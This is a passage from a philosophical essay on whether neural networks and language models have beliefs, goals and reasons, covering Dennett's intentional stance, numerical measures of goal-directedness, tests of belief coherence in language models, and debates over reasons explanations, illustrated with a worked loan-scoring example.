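One worry about reading beliefs from behaviour is that anything will count as a believer. Dennett raises it himself, using the lectern he is speaking from as an example. If the lectern believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, it should stay put, and it does. Dennett rejects this interpretation because it predicts nothing new, since the audience already knew that the lectern would stay put and chose its desires to fit.

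McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that every system can be interpreted as acting optimally, given some goal and some beliefs. They model a goal as an event that the system tries to bring about at least once. An interpretation gives the system a goal and a world that it supposedly believes it is in, and it fits if the system's behaviour gives the best possible chance of reaching the goal in that world. The interpretation that fits may be trivial. For example, if the system "believes" that it will succeed whatever it does, all behaviour is equally good. If a system's behaviour involves no randomness, there is also an interpretation that fits only that behaviour, in which the system believes it will succeed only by doing exactly what it does.

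Being able to interpret a system as having certain beliefs or goals doesn't show that it has them. To fit a goal to behaviour afterwards, the interpreter has to know the behaviour already, and if the behaviour is complicated, the interpretation will be about as long as a full record of it. The philosopher Tyler Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test than Dennett's, based on how hard it is to interpret a system faithfully as having a given pattern. If the system has the pattern, a short program can compute the interpretation. A good interpretation also has to keep working for behaviour the interpreter hasn't seen, which rules out most goals fitted afterwards.

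Thermostats are harder to dismiss, because "it wants the room at 20 degrees and thinks the room is colder" does predict what a thermostat will do. Dennett allows a thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, but he doubts that they are about heat, because the same device, connected differently, could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. Suppose engineers give it an eye that can spot shivering people, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to choose and buy fuel. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs its inner workings could do, until in practice only one interpretation is left. A system this versatile needs a complicated interior, so Dennett's test indirectly constrains what is inside a system even though it is based only on behaviour.

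The philosopher Jonathan Bennett gives a different answer in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many kinds of sensory input, and no single chemical or mechanical explanation covers all of these cases and nothing else. Saying that the animal wants food gives them a single explanation. The thermostat's behaviour already has a single mechanical explanation, so attributing a desire to it would add nothing.

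Taufeeque and colleagues traced much of the Sokoban network's play to one mechanism for extending routes. For someone looking for inner parts, this is evidence that the network has plans. By Bennett's test, it makes the network more like the thermostat, because the more of its play the mechanism explains, the less is left for a desire to explain. I don't expect better tools to settle this disagreement, because it is about the purpose of attributing desires.

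The standard objection in principle to reading beliefs and goals from behaviour is the lookup table. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by finding each reply in an enormous table that its programmers filled in beforehand. Its replies are as sensible as a person's, so treating it as rational predicts them just as well, but most people would say that the programmers did all the thinking.

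Such a table is far too big to build. If the other speaker chooses from 10,000 possible remarks at each of ten turns, there are $10^{40}$ possible conversations. Any real machine that converses well must therefore store its information much more compactly, perhaps in something like beliefs. This is good reason to think that an actual network isn't a lookup table. But the objection in principle remains, since the table would still count as a believer if it existed. An interpretationist has to accept that the table would have beliefs, or add a condition about what goes on inside a believer.

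*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, by Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind (2025), adopts Dennett's approach for practical purposes. It treats an explicit inner representation as possibly enough for a belief, but not necessary. That is a reasonable policy for engineers who want to know what a system will do, and they can follow it without taking a position on Block's machine.

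### A score for goal-directedness

Dennett doesn't say how well the intentional stance has to predict behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns his idea into a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. Given a utility function $U$, which assigns a value to each outcome, it measures how well the hypothesis that a system is pursuing $U$ predicts the system's actions.

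This requires a model of how something that pursues $U$ behaves. A perfect agent always takes the best action, but a system can have a goal and be bad at reaching it. For every level of success that is possible, MacDermott and colleagues therefore use the policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as it can be. ("Entropy" is a measure of randomness.) This avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and its competence. For a single decision, the policies have the form

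$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\, U(a,s)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta\, U(a',s)}}$$

where $U(a,s)$ is the expected utility of action $a$ in situation $s$. The number $\beta$ is the rationality parameter. At zero, the policy chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably. The score of an observed policy $\pi$ is then

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \pi_\beta(a \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

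where $n$ is the number of available actions. In words, it is how much better the goal predicts the system's actions than chance does, with $\beta$ set to whatever value predicts best. If there are several decisions, their contributions add up.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of squares, with cheese to its left or right with equal probability. The mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Let cheese be worth +1 and no cheese −1. The best-fitting $\beta$ makes the model go towards the cheese equally often:

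$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta}} = 0.8, \quad\text{so}\quad e^{2\beta} = 4 \quad\text{and}\quad \beta = \log 2$$

The expected log-probability of the mouse's move under this model is $0.8 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2 = -0.50$. Under random guessing it is $\log \tfrac{1}{2} = -0.69$. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and a mouse that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that avoids the cheese with probability 0.8 also scores 0.19, because the model predicts its moves equally well with a negative $\beta$.

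The score measures the strength of the evidence for a goal. After ten independent trials with the 0.8 mouse, its moves will typically be about seven times as probable if it is after cheese as they would be by chance. After fifty trials, they will typically be about 15,000 times as probable. Mini and colleagues' maze network reached the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes with a fork. If we treat each fork as a single choice between two actions, the network's score is only about 0.09. "It wants cheese" is therefore a poor summary of the network, as Mini and colleagues also found by other means.

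MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score doesn't depend on the units of utility and that it is zero for any outcome the system can't affect. They extend it to cases where the goal is unknown by searching a class of utility functions for the one that predicts best. They tested both versions in a grid of four rows and ten columns, with a cliff along the top and wind that sometimes blows the agent towards it. As they made the agent's moves more random, both scores fell towards zero.

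In another test, the agent still played optimally, but the task was made easier by enlarging the target from one square to as many as four squares along each of two edges. The score for the official goal fell, because succeeding at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares, and a narrower goal that counted only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the official goal did.

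### Agents and devices

An earlier test compares goals with something stronger than chance. In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Orseau and colleagues describe a system either as an agent, by the function it optimises, or as a device, by a direct rule from inputs to outputs. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each description is, given the behaviour $h$:

$$\frac{P(\text{agent} \mid h)}{P(\text{device} \mid h)} = \frac{P(h \mid \text{agent})}{P(h \mid \text{device})} \times \frac{P(\text{agent})}{P(\text{device})}$$

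MacDermott and colleagues describe the method as starting with a probability for every possible utility function, with higher probabilities for simpler ones. It also assumes that an agent usually takes the best action but sometimes acts at random.

How much support a goal gets depends on the rival it is compared with. A toy car that steers towards light would get a perfect score on MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness towards lamps, because chance predicts its behaviour so badly. The rule "turn to the brighter side" predicts the car just as well as a desire for light, so a comparison with devices would give the desire little or no support. A goal has an advantage over a direct rule when the same end calls for many different movements, because the rule would have to list them all. Bennett makes a similar point about animals looking for food. I think this makes the comparison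 with devices the better test of Dennett's idea, although that comparison is harder to carry out.

### What the observer brings

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such score can be an objective measure. They ask what it would mean for the mouse to want the cheese. It might want this piece, any piece, something yellow, or only to stop being hungry. Its behaviour in a small grid fits all of these descriptions, so somebody has to choose which to test. Similarly, a tennis player who wants to win a match may or may not also want to win it by a certain margin.

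Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that the method treats everything except one agent as a fixed environment. Suppose two mice compete for the cheese and can see each other move. If one walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and that depends on what each mouse expects of the other. The calculations quickly become unmanageable. They conclude that such a score describes how well a modelling framework fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

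Some of their examples are less damaging. They note that if there is no cheese in the grid, wandering at random is as good a way of looking for it as any, so nobody can tell whether the mouse is trying to find it. The score is then zero, which seems right for a measure of evidence. MacDermott and colleagues themselves say that a lack of evidence doesn't show a lack of goals.

Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier could not identify a network's task from its raw weights. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded. But raw weights are hard to interpret, and Bush and colleagues had more success with the Sokoban network's activity, which they could also alter to change its moves.

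The objection about the choice of goal is sound, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one drawn from it. An observer chooses whether to ask about cheese or about yellow things, but not how well the answer predicts behaviour. People's beliefs are indeterminate in the same way. Dennett accepts that two interpretations of a person may do equally well, with no further fact about which is correct. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who arrives at the office and says they left their keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether that person believes the keycard is on the bed, in the bedroom or in a coat pocket.

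MacDermott and colleagues also warn that the score depends on which outcomes the observer measures. If the outcomes include the system's own actions, every policy without randomness gets the maximum score, because it perfectly achieves the goal of doing what it does. Measuring how strongly a language model aims at its own text would therefore reveal little. The score also depends on the situations in which the system is observed. In Langosco and colleagues' training mazes, the cheese and the corner would have scored almost the same as goals. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing a system's situation might separate its real goals from ones that merely happen to fit its behaviour.

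### Two unknowns in one act

A further problem is that beliefs and goals have to be inferred from the same behaviour. A mouse that turns left may want cheese and believe that it is on the left, or want to avoid cheese and believe that it is on the right. Goldstein and Levinstein quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who defines beliefs and desires in terms of each other. On his account, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief were true.

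McGregor and colleagues found that, in their framework, a system's goal can't easily be separated from the world it believes it is in, and that the goal can even distort the belief an observer infers. Suppose a visitor wants to ring a doorbell at least once but can't hear whether it works, and so keeps pressing. Another press matters only if the bell hasn't rung yet, so the best policy is the same as that of someone who is sure it hasn't. An observer could therefore infer that the visitor thinks the bell has failed every time, even if the visitor thinks it has probably rung.

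With animals, people usually get around the problem by knowing what the animal wants. According to Smith and colleagues, feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses in most situations, and an observer can infer the animal's belief from its goal and its action. Nobody has a comparable list for language models. "Reduce the loss" doesn't help us work out what a model believes, for the same reason that "leave more descendants" doesn't help us work out what a dog is thinking.

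Smith and colleagues add that a language model's beliefs seem to depend on context far more than an animal's do. A prompt that describes a strange situation might change what the model believes, or it might only lead the model to play a part. When a person says the ice is safe but then walks round the pond, their action suggests that they don't believe it. In a pure conversation with a model, there may be no action to check its words against, only other text that may contradict them.

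### Sixteen questions about one patient

Smolin and Wilder avoid part of this problem by fixing the goal. In most of their prompts, they tell the model when to act or what right and wrong decisions are worth, so its answers mainly reveal its beliefs. They tested nine language models on 500 cases in each of three domains. In one, the model reads a patient's profile and decides whether to screen for chronic kidney disease. In another, it reads the transcript of a Werewolf game, in which villagers try to work out which players are secretly werewolves, and decides whether to vote against a particular player. In the third, it reads about a social-science experiment and predicts which of two conditions gave the higher average result.

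Each model answered 16 separate prompts about every case. One asked for a probability, and two offered a choice of five levels of likelihood. One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve set four levels of stakes, each in three different wordings. For example, a prompt might offer a bet that gains $r$ points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. It might instead say that missing a sick patient is $r$ times as bad as screening a healthy one, or simply give the probability above which to screen. If the model's degree of belief is $p$, it should act in all three wordings when

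$$p\,r > 1 - p, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{1}{r+1}$$

The values of $r$ were 2, 4, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%. A model that assigns disease a 25% probability should accept the bet at four to one and decline it at two to one.

The single number that Smolin and Wilder interpret as a degree of belief, $z$, has to account for all 16 answers about a case. For each decision prompt $j$, they assume that

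$$\log\frac{P(\text{act})}{1-P(\text{act})} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

$\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ are the same for every patient, so only $z$ can explain why a model treats one patient differently from another. Because $\beta_j$ is positive, a stronger belief always makes action more likely. Without a restriction like this, any set of answers would pass the test, because a single number with enough decimal places could encode it.

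They fitted these values on some of the cases and made predictions for others. They inferred $z$ from a model's three statements about likelihood and used it to predict the model's 13 decisions, and they also did the reverse. They measured success mainly by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, where guessing gives 0.5. Concordance was roughly 0.8 to 0.95 for the most capable models, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. The weaker models were much less coherent. Giving each case a second number, or allowing more flexible curves, did not noticeably improve the predictions.

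Predictions for the most capable models also remained accurate in unfamiliar conditions. Smolin and Wilder fitted the link between belief and decision on two of the wordings and applied it to the third, did the same across domains, and then changed both wording and domain at once. The predictions still explained about 60% to 80% of the variation, while those for weaker models got significantly worse. This is some of the best evidence so far that attributing beliefs to a network helps people predict it in new situations. But only the link between belief and decision carried over, so the observer still needed some of the model's answers about the new patient to work out $z$.

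For the best models, one stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined, so an observer can mostly rely on asking the model for its probability. Weaker models were more sensitive to wording. They often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described in other words, an effect largely absent in the strongest models. The weaker models' answers still rise and fall together, which suggests a shared degree of belief that the models turn into numbers and decisions inconsistently, so Smolin and Wilder don't conclude that these models lack beliefs.

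A kidney-risk formula with a threshold attached would be perfectly coherent on the medical cases, but few people would say that it believes anything about the patient. The formula can't also deal with werewolves and survey experiments, so the range of subjects matters as much as the high scores, for the reason Dennett gave when he imagined improving the thermostat. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

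### The model or the run

Slightly rewording a prompt can greatly change a language model's behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein regard this instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that such models have beliefs and desires. They suggest that each conversation might produce a separate agent. On this view, one copy of a model wants to win at chess and has no interest in poetry, while another is writing a poem, and each is easy enough to understand by itself. They also consider the opposite reply, that the model has a single stable goal in all its conversations, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always say what it believes.

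Smolin and Wilder tested whether a belief belongs to a model as a whole or to a particular run. They took 30 cases from each domain and had a model reason about each case five times without giving a number. After each piece of reasoning, they asked for a probability five times, which made 750 answers per model and domain. If beliefs belong to the run, answers about a case should be closer together when they follow the same reasoning, whereas the choice of reasoning shouldn't matter if beliefs belong to the model.

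The shared reasoning typically accounted for about half the variation in the probabilities that a model gave for the same case. This figure comes from only two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, neither among the strongest in the study. It also doesn't measure how large the variation was, and if the runs differed only slightly, half of that difference might not matter.

In a related test, Smolin and Wilder used answers from one run to predict answers from another. The predictions were still better than guessing, but usually worse than those based on the same run, and sometimes much worse. So the belief seems to belong partly to the model and partly to the run. Training gives every copy much the same background knowledge, but a copy that has started to reason about a patient may settle on a view that others don't share. Something similar would probably happen if a doctor could consider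 the same patient five times with no memory of the other occasions. A company may run thousands of copies of a model at once, though, and an overseer who questions one of them learns less about what the others will do than about what that one will do.

### Desires, long tasks and networks without language

Smolin and Wilder did not test for desires. The plain decisions come closest to such a test, because the threshold at which a model chooses to screen a patient shows how it weighs a missed illness against an unnecessary test. Before calling that weighting a desire, researchers would want to see it guide the model elsewhere, including where nobody had asked for a decision. Each decision was also a single choice about a question with two possible answers, and a desire is easiest to see in a longer task, when the first plan fails. Smolin and Wilder leave other kinds of tasks to future work.

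Researchers also can't apply their method directly to the maze or Sokoban networks, which can't read a prompt. They would need many different decisions that all depended on the same fact, and a mouse with five possible actions offers little variety. The goal-directedness score needs no language, but researchers must have access to the environment to try out other policies. MacDermott and colleagues have tested the score only on small grids and warn that the calculation may be intractable in larger settings. They hope to apply it to trained networks by looking for goals defined over a network's internal activity, which would again involve searching for parts inside the network.

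## What a reasons explanation requires, and whether networks meet it

Lucie, the bank customer with a credit score of 550, applies for a loan. Suppose that her bank lends only to people who score at least 600, so it turns her down. When she asks why, it sends her a breakdown of her score. The average applicant scores 655. Lucie's income of $40,000 is below average and costs her 90 points, a late payment costs her 25, and two extra years in the same job earn her 10:

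$$655 - 90 - 25 + 10 = 550$$

Her income counted most. Several methods for explaining networks produce a similar breakdown, and Carnegie Mellon University's *Explanations of Artificial Intelligence* also uses a $40,000 income to illustrate explanations that rank features by importance. If low income was the network's reason for the score, step 3 of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument, that nobody can explain a network's actions by reasons, is false even of ordinary networks.

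### Explaining, motivating and justifying

In *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, Constantine Sandis (2021) distinguishes the reasons why something happens from the reasons for which someone acts. If someone misses a lecture because he overslept, oversleeping is the reason why he missed it, but not a reason for which he acted. If he goes to the doctor because he keeps oversleeping, he is acting on that consideration. Robots' programming and surroundings are reasons why they do what they do. Sandis asks whether robots also act in the light of considerations that they take to favour their actions.

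Philosophers call the considerations that an agent acts on motivating reasons. A normative reason is one that actually counts in favour of an action, roughly as a well-informed and impartial observer would judge it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In Derek Parfit's example, someone jumps into a canal because of a mistaken belief. The belief gives them a motivating reason to jump, but there is no normative reason to. If the canal is frozen and they haven't noticed, there is also a normative reason not to jump, but it doesn't influence them.

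The breakdown gives a reason why Lucie's score was 550. It doesn't show that a low income is a good reason to refuse a loan, which depends on things like how often people with her income repay. It also doesn't show that the network, or anything else, regarded her income as counting against her. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolarova and Schmude (2025) point out that people affected by a decision ask why it is right as well as how it came about, and that describing how it came about doesn't tell them whether it was legitimate. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* argues that what people hope to get from a right to explanation is difficult, perhaps impossible, to extract from an automated system, and recommends judging such systems by their outcomes instead.

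### Belief, desire and cause

If a loan officer had turned Lucie down, the officer might have wanted the bank to get its money back and believed that someone on Lucie's income was unlikely to repay. Donald Davidson called such a pair the agent's primary reason. It consists of a desire, or some other favourable attitude, and a belief that the action would serve it. When he published this account in 1963, many philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein thought that explaining an action by reasons was different from giving its causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, they held that a reasons explanation shows how the action fits into a larger pattern of rational behaviour and, unlike a causal explanation, doesn't depend on laws.

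Davidson agreed about the laws but thought that explaining an action by reasons takes more than fitting it into a pattern. Alice's trip to her office fits her wish to send e-mail and her wish to see her assistant equally well. On Davidson's account, the wish she acted on is the one that caused her to go.

However, a belief and a desire can cause the movement they would justify without being the agent's reason for it. Davidson's best-known example is a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his grip would rid him of both. This thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. He didn't let go on purpose, so he didn't let go for a reason. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. To rule out such cases, Davidson would have had to specify how a belief and a desire must cause an action to be the reason for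 it, and he never managed to. In *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) admits that he anticipated a full set of conditions for intentional action in a footnote to his first paper, and that one of his later essays contradicts that footnote.

Something similar could happen to Lucie. Suppose the application form expects a six-digit income. Hers has only five digits, so her later answers shift one place to the left, and the network receives 15 late payments instead of 1. If she had earned $100,000, she would have got the loan. Her low income caused the refusal, and a method that tries different incomes would correctly show that income made the difference. But neither the bank nor the network treated a low income as a point against her.

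Other philosophers hold that a reasons explanation interprets an action, making it intelligible by showing it in a favourable light from the agent's own point of view. *Reason explanation* (2004) develops one version, in which such explanations answer people's questions about why someone acted, without relying on a background psychological theory. If the loan officer says that Lucie's income was too low, a colleague can ask why that matters, or whether a guarantor would have changed the officer's mind. The officer's first answer makes sense partly because she could answer these questions.

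### Snow and wolves

John Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions* (2022), defends explaining a network's decisions the way people explain their own. He thinks an explanation that lets someone judge whether a decision was justified usually needs only to predict the system's behaviour and to have the structure of beliefs and desires, which keeps it short. For example, we can explain a council's ban on tall buildings without scanning the councillors' brains, by saying that most of them wanted to protect the town's parks and believed the ban would do so.

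Prediction provides a check on explanations. Knowing why a system made a decision requires knowing which factors produced it, and an observer should have been able to predict the decision from those factors. But Zerilli doesn't consider prediction enough. Someone could run an exact copy of a system and predict its output perfectly, yet have no idea why the system produced it.

Zerilli takes the intentional stance, so for him a network's beliefs are whatever plays the part of beliefs when people interpret it. In a network that assesses prisoners for parole, the facts about a prisoner are beliefs that the network receives, and the generalisations it has learned are beliefs that it already had. Suppose that it rates people as high-risk if they are over 21 and their offence scores above 8 for seriousness, or if they have many past offences or have behaved badly. It is then easy to predict that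 it will rate a well-behaved 18-year-old with a first offence of seriousness 7 as low-risk. Real systems can be nearly as simple to predict. Zerilli cites a study of a risk tool that uses 137 variables, whose results could nevertheless be predicted from two, age and number of previous convictions. (As far as he knows, it isn't a neural network.)

Zerilli's clearest example is a network that had learned to tell wolves from huskies. Researchers examined it with LIME, a method that makes small changes to an input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model that behaves like the network for similar inputs. They found that the network relied on snow, because the wolves in its training pictures usually had snow behind them. Zerilli expresses this as an argument: snow indicates a wolf, this picture has snow, so this is a wolf. Anyone can see that this is a bad reason, so Zerilli thinks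 the explanation contains all a person needs to reject the decision.

Some of the problems he accepts are serious. If dozens of features matter about equally to a system, no short explanation will predict its behaviour well. A person can also know which factor a system used and still be unable to judge it. For example, one system found that pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to recover, probably because doctors treat them more aggressively. Nobody could learn that just from knowing that asthma counted in a patient's favour.

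Desires raise a different difficulty for Zerilli. A chess program can try to win, and a thermostat works to restore a temperature, but a parole network only reproduces the kind of answer it learned from its training examples. Its goal seems to be to do whatever it does. Zerilli replies that even a dull goal helps people make predictions. We can't predict what a parole officer who believes a prisoner is dangerous will do unless we know whether he is trying to be accurate or secretly stands to gain from the prisoner's release. Zerilli says we can always safely assume that the network will act on its beliefs. He is writing about networks that learn from labelled examples, and the assumption would be much less safe for a system that plans over many steps.

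Zerilli also concedes that an explanation can leave out beliefs and desires if it is short and predicts well. "It outputs 'wolf' when there is snow" is as short as his version and gives the same predictions, but it doesn't attribute any reasoning to the network. His examples are therefore better evidence against step 4, the claim that people have no other explanation they can use, than against step 3.

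### What a second opinion is for

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give a reason to want more than a short description that predicts well. In their example, a personnel manager called Herbert ranks April, a Black woman, among the three best applicants for a job, but the company's software does not. Herbert knows that such systems can be biased. But the software's ranking may also reflect something he missed, such as a tendency for people with April's combination of qualifications to soon leave for better jobs. Without knowing what led to the software's ranking, he has no good way to decide between it and his own. Baum and colleagues argue that he then can't be fully responsible for the decision, because he can't know whether he is choosing the best candidate or discriminating against one.

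People usually settle such disagreements by comparing reasons, so Baum and colleagues want machines to provide theirs. They say that Herbert and the software might disagree about the facts, such as how much experience April has, or agree on the facts but disagree about what they count for. A fact may favour hiring her, count against it, or cancel something that would otherwise have counted. If April's mother bribed Yale to admit her, the bribe might cancel the value of her degree and also count against hiring her.

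A list of important features leaves out these roles. Suppose Lucie has savings and the bank's network uses one of two rules. Rule A starts everyone at 640 and takes off 90 points for a low income. Rule B starts everyone at 550 and adds 90 points for savings, but ignores savings if the applicant's income is low.

| Applicant | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Savings, low income (Lucie) | 550 | 550 |
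| Savings, higher income | 640 | 640 |
| No savings, low income | 550 | 550 |
| No savings, higher income | 640 | 550 |

Changing one entry at a time, starting from Lucie's application, covers only the first three rows, where the rules agree. The result is that income was worth 90 points under both rules. But her low income counts against her under rule A, whereas under rule B it only cancels something that would otherwise count in her favour. A loan officer who thinks savings should count whatever a person earns would have an objection to rule B that doesn't apply to rule A.

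A motivating reason is usually defined as a consideration that counts in favour of an action "in the agent's eyes". Baum and colleagues loosen this definition so that it can apply to machines. They don't take it to require awareness, and they define a system's motivating reason as information that plays a certain role in determining its output. Semler's *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025) makes the related argument that something without consciousness could still act for moral reasons.

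The difficult part of this definition is the "certain role". Lucie's income also determined the output when a badly designed form garbled her application. If any influence is enough, her income was a motivating reason in that case too, and the definition has the same problem as in the case of the climber's nerves. Baum and colleagues also accept that a network may have no reasoning process to discover. In that case, they suggest, people can construct good enough explanations by interpreting its behaviour from outside. But they want a reasons explanation to cite the information that contributed to the output, not something made up afterwards. An outside observer can often meet that requirement, for instance by testing the fourth row of the table, but identifying the right rule doesn't show that the network took anything to count for or against Lucie.

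### Graff's reply

In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Joris Graff (2025) argues against Zerilli and against Baum and colleagues. He divides theories of motivating reasons into two families and holds that neither fits opaque neural networks.

The first family of accounts identifies an agent's reasons with causes or dispositions. Graff objects that acting for a reason involves taking something to count in favour of what one does. This is a normative attitude, and Graff finds it unclear how the causal states of a black-box model could amount to one. In Lucie's case, the network takes in a low number for her income, multiplies it by other numbers, and outputs a lower score. To conclude that "it held her income against her", we need an account of what holding it against her consists in, beyond the lower score.

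According to interpretative views, the second family, a reasons explanation shows a decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's perspective. Whoever gives the explanation should therefore be able to answer further questions about that perspective accurately, and the decision-maker needs recognisable concerns and beliefs. Graff argues that black-box models and the methods for explaining them meet neither condition. A breakdown of Lucie's score does not show why income should matter or whether a guarantor would help. Running the network again with a guarantor added would produce only another score.

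He recommends treating the outputs of such methods as causal explanations, and warns that users who think they have received reasons may expect too much of the system and rely on it too heavily. Even people who don't care how "reason" is defined can test this worry. When a loan officer gives a reason for a decision, people assume she will treat similar applicants similarly and change her mind if shown a mistake. If they assume the same of a network and it doesn't behave that way, calling the causes of its outputs "reasons" has misled them.

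Graff's argument is less convincing for networks whose inner workings researchers partly understand. In the Sokoban network, states that represent future steps cause the player's moves. The explanation "It pushed the box left because left is on the route to the target" therefore satisfies more of Davidson's account than anything in Lucie's breakdown does. The natural explanation for why the network took a route, that it chose the shorter one, turned out to be wrong, so there is also some fact about why it took that route. But nobody has found anything in the network that treats a route as worth taking.

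The chess network Leela comes closer, because its separate estimate of the chance of winning often favoured the right move even when the network chose another. Davidson held that in people, too, the reason that moves someone most need not be the one they judge best, which is how a person can knowingly act against their better judgement. The 90 points in Lucie's breakdown measure only how much difference her income made. To find out how strong a reason the network rated it, researchers would need something like Leela's separate estimate, and nothing in the breakdown suggests that there is one.

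Eva Schmidt and Kevin Baum, two of the philosophers Graff criticises, have continued to defend their position. In *The Reasons of AI Systems*, they and their colleagues start from the premise that people use AI systems because they work so well, and argue that practical reasons can sometimes explain the systems' outputs. In an abstract for Utrecht University's *Opportunities and Limits of Artificial Moral Agents* (2026), Schmidt adds that these explanations can describe what really drives the outputs, and need not be convenient fictions. A system's success needs explaining, and a system that responds to the right facts in many different situations will look as if it were guided by reasons. But a good alarm clock also serves its owner well, because its makers had reasons for building it as they did. To show that a system has reasons of its own, the argument needs a kind of success that a designer's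 reasons wouldn't explain. Success might be of this kind when training, rather than a designer, found the solution.

Graff has since gone further in his doctoral thesis, *Decision-makers without Reasons* (2026). He argues that no AI system that exists now or is likely in the foreseeable future has moral reasons, because such systems don't share the human "form of life", a phrase from Wittgenstein. On this view, whether a system has moral reasons depends more on human concerns such as shame, promises and illness than on any mechanism. He may be right about moral reasons, but a chess player's reason for giving up a knight seems to require much less shared life.

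### Who turned Lucie down

The network gave Lucie a score of 550, and the bank refused her a loan because it had already decided to refuse everyone below 600. The bank wanted its loans repaid and, because of the score, believed Lucie was a bad risk. These are a desire and a belief of the sort Davidson had in mind, so the refusal has an ordinary reasons explanation, at least if banks can have reasons. The network contributed to the belief, much as a smoke alarm contributes to the belief that there is a fire. Zerilli had trouble finding a desire in networks of this kind, perhaps because the desire belongs to the people who use them.

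When Gato controls a robot arm, by contrast, its output moves the arm directly, and there is no one in the bank official's role who could have a reason for the movement. There would also be no such person if a bank let Gato's successors approve and pay out loans on their own. Step 3 is therefore more worrying for systems that act than for systems that advise, even if their networks are equally opaque.

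### A reason for every neuron

Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, start with a mathematical theory of reasons and apply it to single neurons. They treat reasons somewhat like physical forces. A reason pushes towards some propositions and away from others with a certain strength, and reasons can be added together. For example, black clouds and a bad weather forecast are each a reason to expect rain, and together they are a stronger one.

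Their method begins with a list of situations in which people might use the network, which they call possible worlds. A neuron's reasons vector is the list of its activations in those situations. Suppose there are just four situations, each a past borrower from Lucie's bank:

| Borrower | Income | Outcome | Neuron's activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Defaulted | 2 |
| 2 | High | Defaulted | 1 |
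| 3 | Low | Repaid | 0 |
| 4 | High | Repaid | 0 |

Imagine an observer who knows that a file belongs to one of these four but not which one, and so gives each a probability of one quarter. The neuron's vector $r$ changes these probabilities according to

$$b'(w_k) = \frac{e^{r_k}\, b(w_k)}{\sum_j e^{r_j}\, b(w_j)}$$

where $b(w_k)$ is the probability of borrower $k$ beforehand and $b'(w_k)$ is the probability afterwards. The factors $e^{r_k}$ are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1, so the probability that the borrower defaulted rises from 50% to 83%. The strength of the reason for a proposition $A$ is half the logarithm of the change in its odds:

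$$D = \tfrac{1}{2} \log \frac{b'(A)\,/\,b'(\text{not } A)}{b(A)\,/\,b(\text{not } A)}$$

For "the borrower defaulted", the odds go from 1 to about 5.05, which gives a strength of 0.81. For "the borrower has a low income", the same neuron has a strength of 0.41. A negative strength would count against a proposition. Because one neuron can support several propositions to different degrees, the method can handle neurons that respond to unrelated things. To interpret a group of neurons, the method adds their vectors.

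Hornischer and Leitgeb first tested this on a well-known small network that recognises handwritten digits, using 1,024 images as the possible worlds. Neurons in the early layers gave only weak support to claims such as "this is a 3", while those in later layers counted more strongly for or against them. To see whether changing neurons would change the output, the researchers took the 20 neurons in one late layer that counted most strongly against a given digit and pushed their activations in the opposite direction. For nine of the ten digits, the network then misread every image it was tested on. They note that getting the network to output a particular wrong digit is harder. By changing the 20 neurons that counted most strongly for the digit they wanted, they succeeded in about 60% of cases for seven of the ten digits.

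They also used the strengths as a target for further training, which raised the success rates in the second test. They report that such training can make networks more robust and fairer. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, the calculation itself needs no training, only running the network on each input and recording the activations.

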